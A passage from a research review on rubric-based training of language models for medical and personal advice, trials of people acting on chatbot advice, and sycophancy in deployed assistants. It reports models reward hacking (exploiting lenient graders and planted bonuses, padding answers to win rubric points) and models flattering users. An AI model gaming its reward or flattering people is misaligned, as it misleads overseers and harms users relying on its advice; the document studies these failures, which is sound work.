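Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this problem by using one grader for training and different ones for evaluation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with rubrics from an automatically generated collection. The training grader was either the cheap GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, applied the same rubrics as reference graders but had no effect on training. For medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the reference graders on 82.9% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%.

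With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the training reward kept rising after the reference graders' scores had levelled off. Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly begun to credit. In medicine, all three reference graders rejected 39% of these (by weight) at first and 65% by the end. Some rejections would happen even without reward hacking, because an unreliable grader changes its verdicts at random, so the increase is better evidence of reward hacking than the level. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

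HealthBench scores followed a similar course. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, they rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277. With GPT-OSS-120B, they reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

The graders made three kinds of mistakes, each about a third of the total. They gave credit when an answer met only some parts of a criterion, when it implied a point but never stated it, or when it gave a related idea instead of the required one. In the fever example, a grader making the third kind of mistake might accept "see a doctor if you're worried" as a warning that young babies need urgent care. Both training graders made the same kinds of mistakes, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many as the other.

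Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without using the reference graders. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. When this gap stopped shrinking, the model had largely stopped improving. The measure is useful when the grader is unreliable, but because it is based on the rubric, it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

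### When the rubric leaves something out

A more accurate grader didn't solve the whole problem. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three reference models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show where the answers got worse:

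| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the points in these rubrics were for including something, and 8.6% were for being correct or avoiding a fault. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. Each claim was about as likely to be false as before, so the extra errors seem to have come from making more claims.

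Training also taught the model to add safety warnings. The share of points it earned for them rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, but its safety rating fell slightly. A line like "consult a healthcare provider" can earn points without making the rest of the advice safer.

The untrained model could already meet most of the criteria. The reference graders scored it 0.75 with the rubric in its prompt and 0.25 without. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, training never raised the score without the rubric in the prompt above about 0.4. Much of the difficulty is apparently in guessing what the rubric's author wanted, and a long answer easily covers more guesses.

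The judges had instructions to penalise padding and count false claims, which may have exaggerated the decline. The decline was also smaller on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41 and safety hardly changed. Still, a fall in factual correctness is a serious fault in medical advice, even if readers like detail.

### Planting a bias on purpose

Real graders have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one bias at a time:

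reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if a certain feature is present, otherwise 0)

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with scores that gave a bonus to answers containing a certain feature, which was particular words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the answer itself or a fixed layout. With the bonus, an answer with an ordinary score of 0.5 beats an answer that scores 0.9 but lacks the feature. They tested each type of bonus on HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following tasks, and the model learned to exploit it in six of the eight runs.

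Some planted biases did more damage than others. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. It scored 43.2 after training with a bonus for blessings and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

The model started exploiting a bias sooner if the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. The earliest exploitation began at step 68, while self-praise took more than 450 steps. Warmth and confidence often accompany good advice, so training could exaggerate them early, when the replies still look fine. But the planted bonus was large and perfectly consistent, so the experiment is better evidence of how this kind of reward hacking develops than of how common it is.

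### Adding up the points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows the same reversal on doctors' own criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics. Its score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria (coverage) rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the consensus criteria (appropriateness), which they had not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

The trained model's replies were about four times as long. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' consensus criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in verbose text. In another case, the advice to call emergency services did not appear until 2,165 characters into the reply.

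To find out why, the researchers edited the untrained model's replies and recalculated the training reward on a 100-point scale. Naming an extra item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless, high-risk test changed it by only 0.3, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Even rewording a reply without changing its meaning changed the reward by about 1 point. A model could therefore leave out the most important advice, mention one more possible cause and still get a higher reward.

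The researchers blame the practice of adding up points, because a reply can make up for failing a vital criterion by meeting easy ones. Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups before training. A reply earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points.

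Suppose the two criteria about the baby's age and urgent care form one group with the ban on aspirin, and the thermometer criterion is its own group. Penalties add to a group's weight, so the groups are worth 19 and 2 points. The reply that recommends aspirin now scores 0% instead of 47%. The reply that omits urgent care but explains the thermometer scores 2/21, or about 10%.

The researchers compared ProRubric with several other changes:

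| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Points added up, replies 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Points added up, critical criteria worth triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric plus a criterion for appropriateness | 43.1 | 35.3 |

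Shorter replies and heavier weights made almost no difference, but changing how the points were combined recovered a third or more of the lost appropriateness. This only partly supports the researchers' explanation, because most of the loss remained. Mahmoud and colleagues instead blame rubrics that leave out important faults. The results also support this explanation, because adding one criterion about answering the question and staying in scope raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, even when the points were simply added up.

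Training the model to imitate example answers with high rubric scores, a simpler method than ProRubric, raised appropriateness to 66.3, well above the untrained model's score, and achieved about the same coverage as ProRubric. Imitation lowered the model's score on a medical exam by 5.7 points, while ProRubric left it almost unchanged. For advice to patients, that drop seems preferable to losing a third of the original appropriateness, as happened with ProRubric.

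All these scores come from an AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agreed with doctors slightly less often than doctors agreed with one another. Ordinary rubric training lowered appropriateness by 28 points on this judge's scores, but by 8 points on the scores of a second judge from the same family as the training grader, so it is clearer that appropriateness fell than how much it fell.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) trains on one kind of criterion at a time, such as completeness and then accuracy, to try to keep easy criteria from hiding failures on hard ones. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 0.716 on HealthBench, compared with 0.690 after ordinary rubric training. Three other model sizes gained between 0.01 and 0.03. But the HealthBench score also adds up points across criteria, so it can't show whether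 the model stopped trading accuracy for completeness.

### Rubrics or plain comparisons

Rubrics have an advantage when a judge has to check particular facts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), at Google, developed RubricsTree, a set of more than 100 yes-or-no criteria based on 4,000 questions to a health assistant. An AI judge using it reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.787 with a panel of six experts, only one of whom was a physician, compared with 0.431 for a judge that rated replies on general principles.

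The researchers then gave the assistant false health data, such as wrong blood-sugar readings. The judge using RubricsTree marked the resulting replies down at least 97% of the time, while the other judge did so only 49–58% of the time. The other judge rated replies instead of comparing pairs, but it had the same difficulty of weighing everything at once.

A rubric is less likely to catch errors that nobody listed. The judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' study noticed the decline in factual correctness only when they worked without the rubric. But comparing answers without a rubric isn't a reliable substitute. When two AI judges did this for science answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the rubric-trained model in almost 99% of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained one in 90%. DeepSeek seems to have valued completeness more. For correctness,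 it therefore makes sense to train on specific criteria and check the results with several judges who haven't seen those criteria.

A rubric can make the judge look for a dangerous step that a comparison might miss, but if the rubric simply adds up points, points for good writing can still outweigh the penalty for that step. It offers much better protection if a dangerous fault cancels the score, though someone would still have to decide which faults are that serious. Doctors disagreed on about a quarter of HealthBench judgements about emergency referrals, so a strict rule would also reject some replies that many doctors consider safe.

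## Trials with people who act on AI advice

A reply to "My baby has a fever" can meet every criterion in a doctor's rubric and still fail to help. The parent may not have mentioned that the baby is six weeks old, may skip the line about urgent care, or may read it and decide to wait until morning. To find out whether guidance helps, researchers have to give it to people, then check what they did and whether they were better off. Few trials do this. Most measure only what people decide about a hypothetical illness, what they say they intend to do, or whether they recall following the advice.

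### Health decisions

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 people, selected to resemble the UK adult population. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out. They had to say what the condition might be and what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Three groups each used one chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine.

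Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that when researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and picked a suitable course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and picked a suitable action less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. They may even have been worse at naming the condition. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people who used search engines named it correctly more than 40% of the time, a statistically significant difference.

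The two gaps suggest different problems. The models could nearly always name the condition on their own, but users working with them did so about 60 percentage points less often, which points to a failure of communication. For the course of action, the models were wrong in 44% of cases even when given the full scenario, so many people would still have received bad advice if communication had been perfect.

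The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see where information was lost. Participants often left out details or gave them a few at a time, because they didn't know which ones mattered. The replies often mixed good and bad suggestions, and participants struggled to tell them apart. Some ignored a correct diagnosis. These losses multiply. If 70% of users gave the right details, 70% of those users got a reply that included the right condition, and 70% of that group picked it out, only 34% of all users would end up with the right answer.

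Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two participants described the same scenario, a dangerous bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told them to get medical help immediately. The other described a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room. Following that advice with a real bleed could be fatal. A doctor would probably have asked how quickly the headache started.

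HealthBench can't measure most of these losses because it scores a reply to a prewritten conversation. Tests with simulated users didn't predict them either, perhaps because simulated users tend to reveal too much in their first message.

The three models were among the best available in late 2024. Newer models score higher on medical benchmarks, but a lack of medical knowledge wasn't the main obstacle to naming the condition. Newer models may have closed some of the gap if they ask better questions, but finding out would take another trial. The participants also weren't ill, whereas someone with a real headache knows how it started, although they may be too frightened or in too much pain to explain it well.

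### Hands-on work

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer trial of guidance for physical work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on a series of tasks for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models beforehand. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

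Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not significant (P = 0.759). So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large benefit. By a standard power calculation, AI would have had to raise the completion rate to about 20%, three times the rate without it, for the trial to have an 80% chance of a significant result. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI being a serious hindrance or a considerable help.

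In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. That could matter to someone with more than eight weeks, but getting further isn't always an advantage, since someone who stops halfway through work on a light switch may be worse off than someone who never removed the cover.

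The trial compared AI with the internet, which already has guides and videos, so it doesn't show how AI compares with no help at all. It tested the leading models of mid-2025, and newer models may do better.

### Personal advice

Researchers can seldom check personal advice against known right answers, as they could in the medical trial, or see whether a task succeeded, as they could in the laboratory. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) therefore asked people what they had done and how they felt. The researchers, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents. Each participant chose a topic (health, careers or relationships), answered questions about it, and was randomly assigned to one of nine conditions for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

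Eight of the conditions covered every combination of three changes to the chatbot's instructions:

- detailed guidance on safe practice, based on psychological therapies, or only minimal guidance
- a request for concrete actions or for general advice
- access to the participant's personal details and survey answers, or no access

In the ninth condition, the control, participants talked about their hobbies and interests.

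About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later. In the eight advice conditions, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the control condition, where the chatbot had also made suggestions. Access to personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, and the other two changes had no clear effect.

People didn't become more cautious when more was at stake. More than 60% followed advice that an AI judge had rated as high-stakes, meaning consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. Among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% followed the advice. The chatbot's overall sycophancy had no clear relationship with whether people followed its advice, but in an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow it when the chatbot had flattered them.

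Clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors graded sample replies for safety, and the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate their grades. This model screened every message during the trial, and the system replaced flagged messages before participants saw them. After reviewing the flagged messages, the researchers judged 0.09% of all GPT-4o's messages potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 people, about 1% of the sample, would have seen at least one. The instructions about safe practice made no detectable difference to this rate.

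The true rate may be higher, because the review covered only messages that the screening model flagged. In a test, that model was 96% accurate at separating safe advice from harmful advice, but the test left out the middle level of the five-point harm scale, where mistakes are most likely.

Following the advice didn't seem to make people better off. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into one measure of well-being. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the difference had disappeared (−0.02, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.04), and both groups had roughly returned to their starting scores. Symptoms of depression or anxiety worsened by a clinically meaningful amount in 6% to 8% of participants in each condition, with no detectable difference between conditions.

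People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't. But the same was true of people who followed suggestions about their hobbies, and the difference was, if anything, larger for them. Perhaps people who act on a chatbot's suggestions were already prepared to change something in their lives.

Measures of general well-being can miss whether advice worked. Someone who asks for a pay rise on a chatbot's advice and gets it may give the same answers to a depression questionnaire as before. The trial also had no group that talked to a friend or to nobody, so it can't show whether a conversation with GPT-4o is better than either. Participants reported their own behaviour, and some may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers hoped they had. The trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024 and tested only single conversations, mostly about fairly minor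 problems.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had no information about participants in one group, received summaries of earlier conversations in another, and received a personal profile of each participant in a third. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much newer model than GPT-4o, wrote the profiles from a long questionnaire.

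As the days went by, participants in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot, came to think it more competent and useful, and grew more willing to take its advice. Personalisation had little effect on most of these changes. After the first conversation, people with a personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice, even in the group that relied on summaries. There was nothing to summarise yet, so the instructions to personalise may have put people off. In a separate task about unusual uses for a household object, personalisation didn't lead people to accept more of the chatbot's impossible suggestions.

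By the end of the five days, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with human advisers fell during that time, except that comfort with friends and experts held steady in the group with profiles. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so something other than the conversations may have caused the fall. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone's relationships improved.

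### Advice that people rate highly

Ratings can be collected in minutes, while following up with people takes weeks, so a company would like to know whether highly rated advice is also good advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers and personal trainers, to judge replies to 50 Reddit posts about self-discipline. Each post came with a reply from GPT-4o, a reply from GPT-5 and two highly rated human replies, and the raters didn't know who had written which.

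Raters preferred replies from both GPT-4o and GPT-5 to the human ones. The preference was stronger when they imagined the person following the advice for several months and ranked the replies by long-term benefit. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5 on almost every quality, although GPT-5's replies seemed a little less sycophantic. The two models' rankings did not differ significantly.

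Part of the preference may be for length. In a second study, 49 raters compared versions of the replies edited by a model, which was always told to make only small changes and keep the original message. When the model looked for gaps in the top human replies itself, with no length limit, they still grew from an average of 113 words to 317, and raters ranked them best overall. When it had to follow suggestions from the first study's raters and stay close to the original length, the edited human replies averaged 120 words and came last. The ranking by long-term benefit was also only a prediction, because nobody followed the advice. The researchers didn't assess the advice's safety either.

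In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how highly rated advice affects people's plans. In two of the three experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot set up to either approve or criticise. The approving chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

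The table compares the approving version with the critical one. The first column of results comes from the experiment in which everyone knew the reply was from an AI.

| Measure | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the advice | about 9% higher | about 9% higher |
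| Wish to use the model again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Participants also trusted the approving model more and often called it "objective" or "fair". In the other experiment with imagined conflicts, people who were told that a human had written the reply rated it more highly, but its effect on their judgement was about the same, so labelling advice as AI-generated probably wouldn't protect people from its influence.

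Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the difference came from approval making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more willing to apologise. They also measured intentions and letters but didn't check whether anyone made peace. In the real conflicts, the chatbot was given only one side, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The evidence of harm is clearer for the imagined conflicts, where there was at least a consensus on who was in the wrong.

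The same replies raised both the ratings and people's certainty that they themselves were right, which is worrying for a company that trains on ratings. But Cheng and colleagues changed the chatbot's behavior without changing its training, so they can't show that training on such ratings produces the approving version.

### A trial that compared training methods

None of the trials above isolates the effect of preference-based fine-tuning. The human study of hindsight training compared two training methods, but only for imaginary purchases. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, compared training methods in open-ended conversations. In 2023, 1,500 people had rated replies from various language models. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, talked to four systems without knowing which was which:

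- Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it
- the same model after direct preference optimisation on everyone's ratings
- the same model after similar training that also learned a code for each person
- a released Llama model with a description of the user in its instructions

The personal code is a set of ten learned vectors that the system places in front of the user's message. Its training combines two versions of the usual loss:

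loss = α × (loss with this person's code) + (1 − α) × (loss with a generic code)

Here α sets how much the training emphasises the individual. The generic code captures preferences people tend to share and is also used for new users.

Participants talked about their values, a controversial subject, their emotional well-being and anything else they liked. After one reply from each system, they chose the model with personal codes 31.8% of the time, the one trained on everyone's ratings 28.5%, the released model 22.0% and the one with a description 17.7%. After full conversations, they rated the two fine-tuned models 5.8 and 4.3 points above the released one on a 100-point scale. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on people's ratings in general rather than from adapting to the individual.

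An AI judge scored the systems' behavior on scales from 1 to 10. The two fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two systems on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on acting like a friend and 0.46 higher on giving specific, tailored answers. Across all conversations, after adjusting for length, people's ratings were 4.9 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.3 higher for each point of sycophancy and 1.1 higher for each point of friendliness. Multiplying these increases by the differences between the systems suggests that specificity would account for roughly 2.2 points of the fine-tuned models' advantage in ratings, sycophancy for 1.1 and friendliness for 0.7. These are correlations, but they suggest that preference training improved the advice in one important respect, its specificity, and also made it more flattering.

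The fine-tuned models' first replies were also longer, averaging 355 characters compared with 306 for the released model, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. Adjusting for length removed much of the fine-tuned models' advantage, but the model with personal codes kept a significant lead.

This trial gives more direct evidence about preference training than the others, because the models trained on people's ratings started from the same released model. Meta had already done preference training on that model, so the comparison shows the effect of adding more. The model is also small and dates from 2024. The trial ended with ratings, so it doesn't show whether anyone acted on the conversations or benefited from them.

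Simulated users would have been a poor substitute for the participants. When GPT-4o played each participant and held its own conversations, it ranked the four systems in the same overall order as people did. But it picked the participant's favourite only 32% of the time, where chance would give 25%. By comparison, participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

### Asking people again later

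Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tried to collect hindsight feedback from people during their ordinary use of AI models. Their system, BITE, is an extension for the Chrome browser, and it works as follows:

1. When someone uses ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, a separate language model checks whether the conversation belongs to one of nine topics, such as travel, homework or relationships.
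2. If it does, a pop-up asks the user to rate the conversation on qualities such as trustworthiness, accuracy and relevance.
3. The extension then watches the user's Gmail for an email on the same topic with similar wording.
4. When it finds one, it shows the original conversation and asks the user to rate it again.
5. It also asks permission to share the relevant browsing history from the time in between.

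A traveller might therefore rate a suggested itinerary once after the conversation and again when a booking confirmation arrives by email. BITE asks for the second rating if the similarity between the conversation and the email is above 0.5. It calculates similarity by dividing the number of different words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. Short emails can't easily reach this threshold. If a conversation contains 300 different words and an email contains 80, their similarity can't exceed 80 / 300, or about 0.27, even if every word in the email also appears in the conversation.

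Eight people used BITE for two weeks, and it recorded 182 conversations. Of these, 71 received a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first. The table shows how often the second rating differed.

| Quality | Changed | Higher later | Lower later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 |

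Most of the ratings that changed went down. One participant had confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy was no longer in force. A rating given right after the conversation couldn't have reflected that mistake. Another participant raised their ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several research papers.

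Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and this is weak evidence. If nothing had really changed, five independent tests would still have a 23% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The evidence is also weaker than the number of ratings suggests, because so few people gave them. All 29 changes in clarity were downward, yet the p-value was 0.068. The test gives that value when only four people's ratings change, all in the same direction, so the 29 changes probably came from about four participants.

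No group gave second ratings without receiving a related email, so the fall in trust may have come from being asked twice. One participant said that the repeated surveys made them more suspicious of the chatbot's praise. The email also shows only that something related may have happened, since a receipt for a dimmer switch, for example, arrives before anyone knows whether the switch flickers.

The study therefore shows only that a browser extension can ask people for a second rating later, and that they will give one for a reasonable share of their conversations. Gebreegziabher and colleagues didn't train a model on the ratings or record exactly which version of each chatbot people used. At the same rate, it would take roughly 3,700 people two weeks to provide about 33,000 second ratings, the number of prompts InstructGPT had for its reward model. Most of those ratings would be about homework,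 which made up 69% of the recorded conversations. A wait of 44 hours is long enough to try a recipe or run some code, but someone who had decided to take the job at the start-up might not have resigned from their old one yet.

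## Evidence from assistants in public use

ChatGPT users can rate a reply by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on these ratings, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This is the clearest public case of a company training a widely used assistant on users' immediate approval and regretting the result.

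### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the last stage of training combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update included better use of feedback, fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT use what it knows about a user. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

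OpenAI didn't publish the weights of these signals, but an invented example shows how the changes can add up. Suppose a frank reply earns 1 point more total reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.4. With β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, a model trained with only one of the changes would give the flattering reply about once in 400 times. With all three, the flattering reply would lead by 0.2, and the model would give it 88% of the time.

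Before the release, the results of OpenAI's behaviour tests on prepared questions generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. In that trial, it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of replies and how much people used the model. The clicks were also part of the new training reward, so they were unlikely to reveal a problem with that reward.

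Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but it didn't require a sycophancy test before release. It had to choose between good metrics and a few testers' impressions, and it released the model because the trial users liked it. It later described the decision as "the wrong call".

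The release finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The episode fits what Williams and colleagues had found with simulated users. It is weaker evidence about the cause than their study, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report testing the same update without the new reward. OpenAI wrote that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift.

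OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts explains how it would measure that. The company was more specific about its release process, saying it would test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when users in a trial liked the model. It also admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus.

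In August 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT should stop giving direct answers to questions like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" and instead help people think them through, according to the technology site GizChina. OpenAI also worked with more than 90 doctors on rubrics for judging complex multi-turn conversations.

Many users disliked GPT-5, the less flattering model that followed. The Nightly's *ChatGPT-5 hasn't fully fixed its most concerning problem* reports that some complained of "losing a friend overnight" when it replaced the earlier models. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that in October OpenAI's head of product declared a "Code Orange" over competition, that GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users emotionally, and that the company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. None of this proves that OpenAI made its models more sycophantic again, but the company clearly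 still had commercial reasons to please users after the rollback.

### How often Claude flatters people who ask for guidance

For Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), researchers took a random sample of 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and narrowed it to about 639,000 from different users. An AI classifier then picked out 37,657 conversations, about 6%, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. These include questions about whether to take a particular job, but not requests for facts about the job market. The definition presumably excludes most requests for how-to instructions too.

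Health and wellness made up 27% of these conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the replies were sycophantic by checking whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly.

It found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships were a much more common topic than spirituality and accounted for about a third of sycophantic conversations. The rate across the other topics combined was about 7%. Claude often agreed that a partner or friend was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

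Users also pushed back more often in conversations about relationships (21%) than in those about other topics (15% on average). Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic suggests that Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it hard for Claude to stay neutral under pressure, especially when the user has given only one side of the story.

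Some of that gap follows from the definition, since a model can't abandon its position under challenge if nobody challenges it. Pushback can't explain much of the difference between topics. If the 18% and 9% rates applied everywhere, relationship conversations would be sycophantic 10.9% of the time and other conversations 10.4% of the time, which is a much smaller difference than 25% versus 7%. Both estimates are also above the reported overall rate of 9%, so Anthropic may have measured the effect of pushback on a different set of conversations. Either pushback increases sycophancy much more in conversations about relationships, or one-sided stories make Claude sycophantic even when nobody argues.

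### Training Claude to withstand pushback

Anthropic used these findings to train two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview:

1. Researchers identified the kinds of pushback that tended to produce sycophantic replies, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a flood of one-sided detail.
2. They built artificial conversations about relationships around these patterns.
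3. Claude wrote two replies to each conversation.
4. A separate copy of Claude graded how well the replies followed Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the values and behaviour the company wants from the model.

Anthropic doesn't describe how it turned the grades into training updates, but two graded replies to the same prompt are enough for a preference comparison. The important difference from thumbs-up data is that the person in the scenario, who wants Claude to agree that their partner is a villain, doesn't grade the replies. The grade is still a form of immediate approval, though, because the grader doesn't find out what happened to the relationship.

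Anthropic tested the new models on real guidance conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations through the feedback button. The new model received part of each conversation, with Claude's earlier replies presented as its own, and wrote the next reply. This is a hard test because Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation, but has to contradict the earlier replies to avoid being sycophantic.

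Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, when giving relationship guidance. Opus 4.7 and the other new model also improved across guidance topics. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

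Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training data caused the improvement, because many other things change between models and it didn't train a version of Opus 4.7 without the data. The choice of conversations may also exaggerate the improvement. If some were included because Opus 4.6 had failed on them, the test would be harder for Opus 4.6 than for a new model with different weaknesses. The results also don't show how often the new models flatter people in ordinary use, because every conversation in the test had already gone wrong once.

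Reducing sycophancy doesn't necessarily improve guidance, as Kumar and colleagues found when their Reddit-trained model became cynical. Anthropic says good guidance should also be honest and preserve people's autonomy. It calls these qualities more nuanced than sycophancy and has only begun to monitor them.

### Conversations that could weaken people's own judgement

An assistant can avoid flattery and still take over decisions that people would want to make themselves. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. In their definition, a conversation disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. Since a transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, the researchers mostly measured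 the potential for three kinds of harm:

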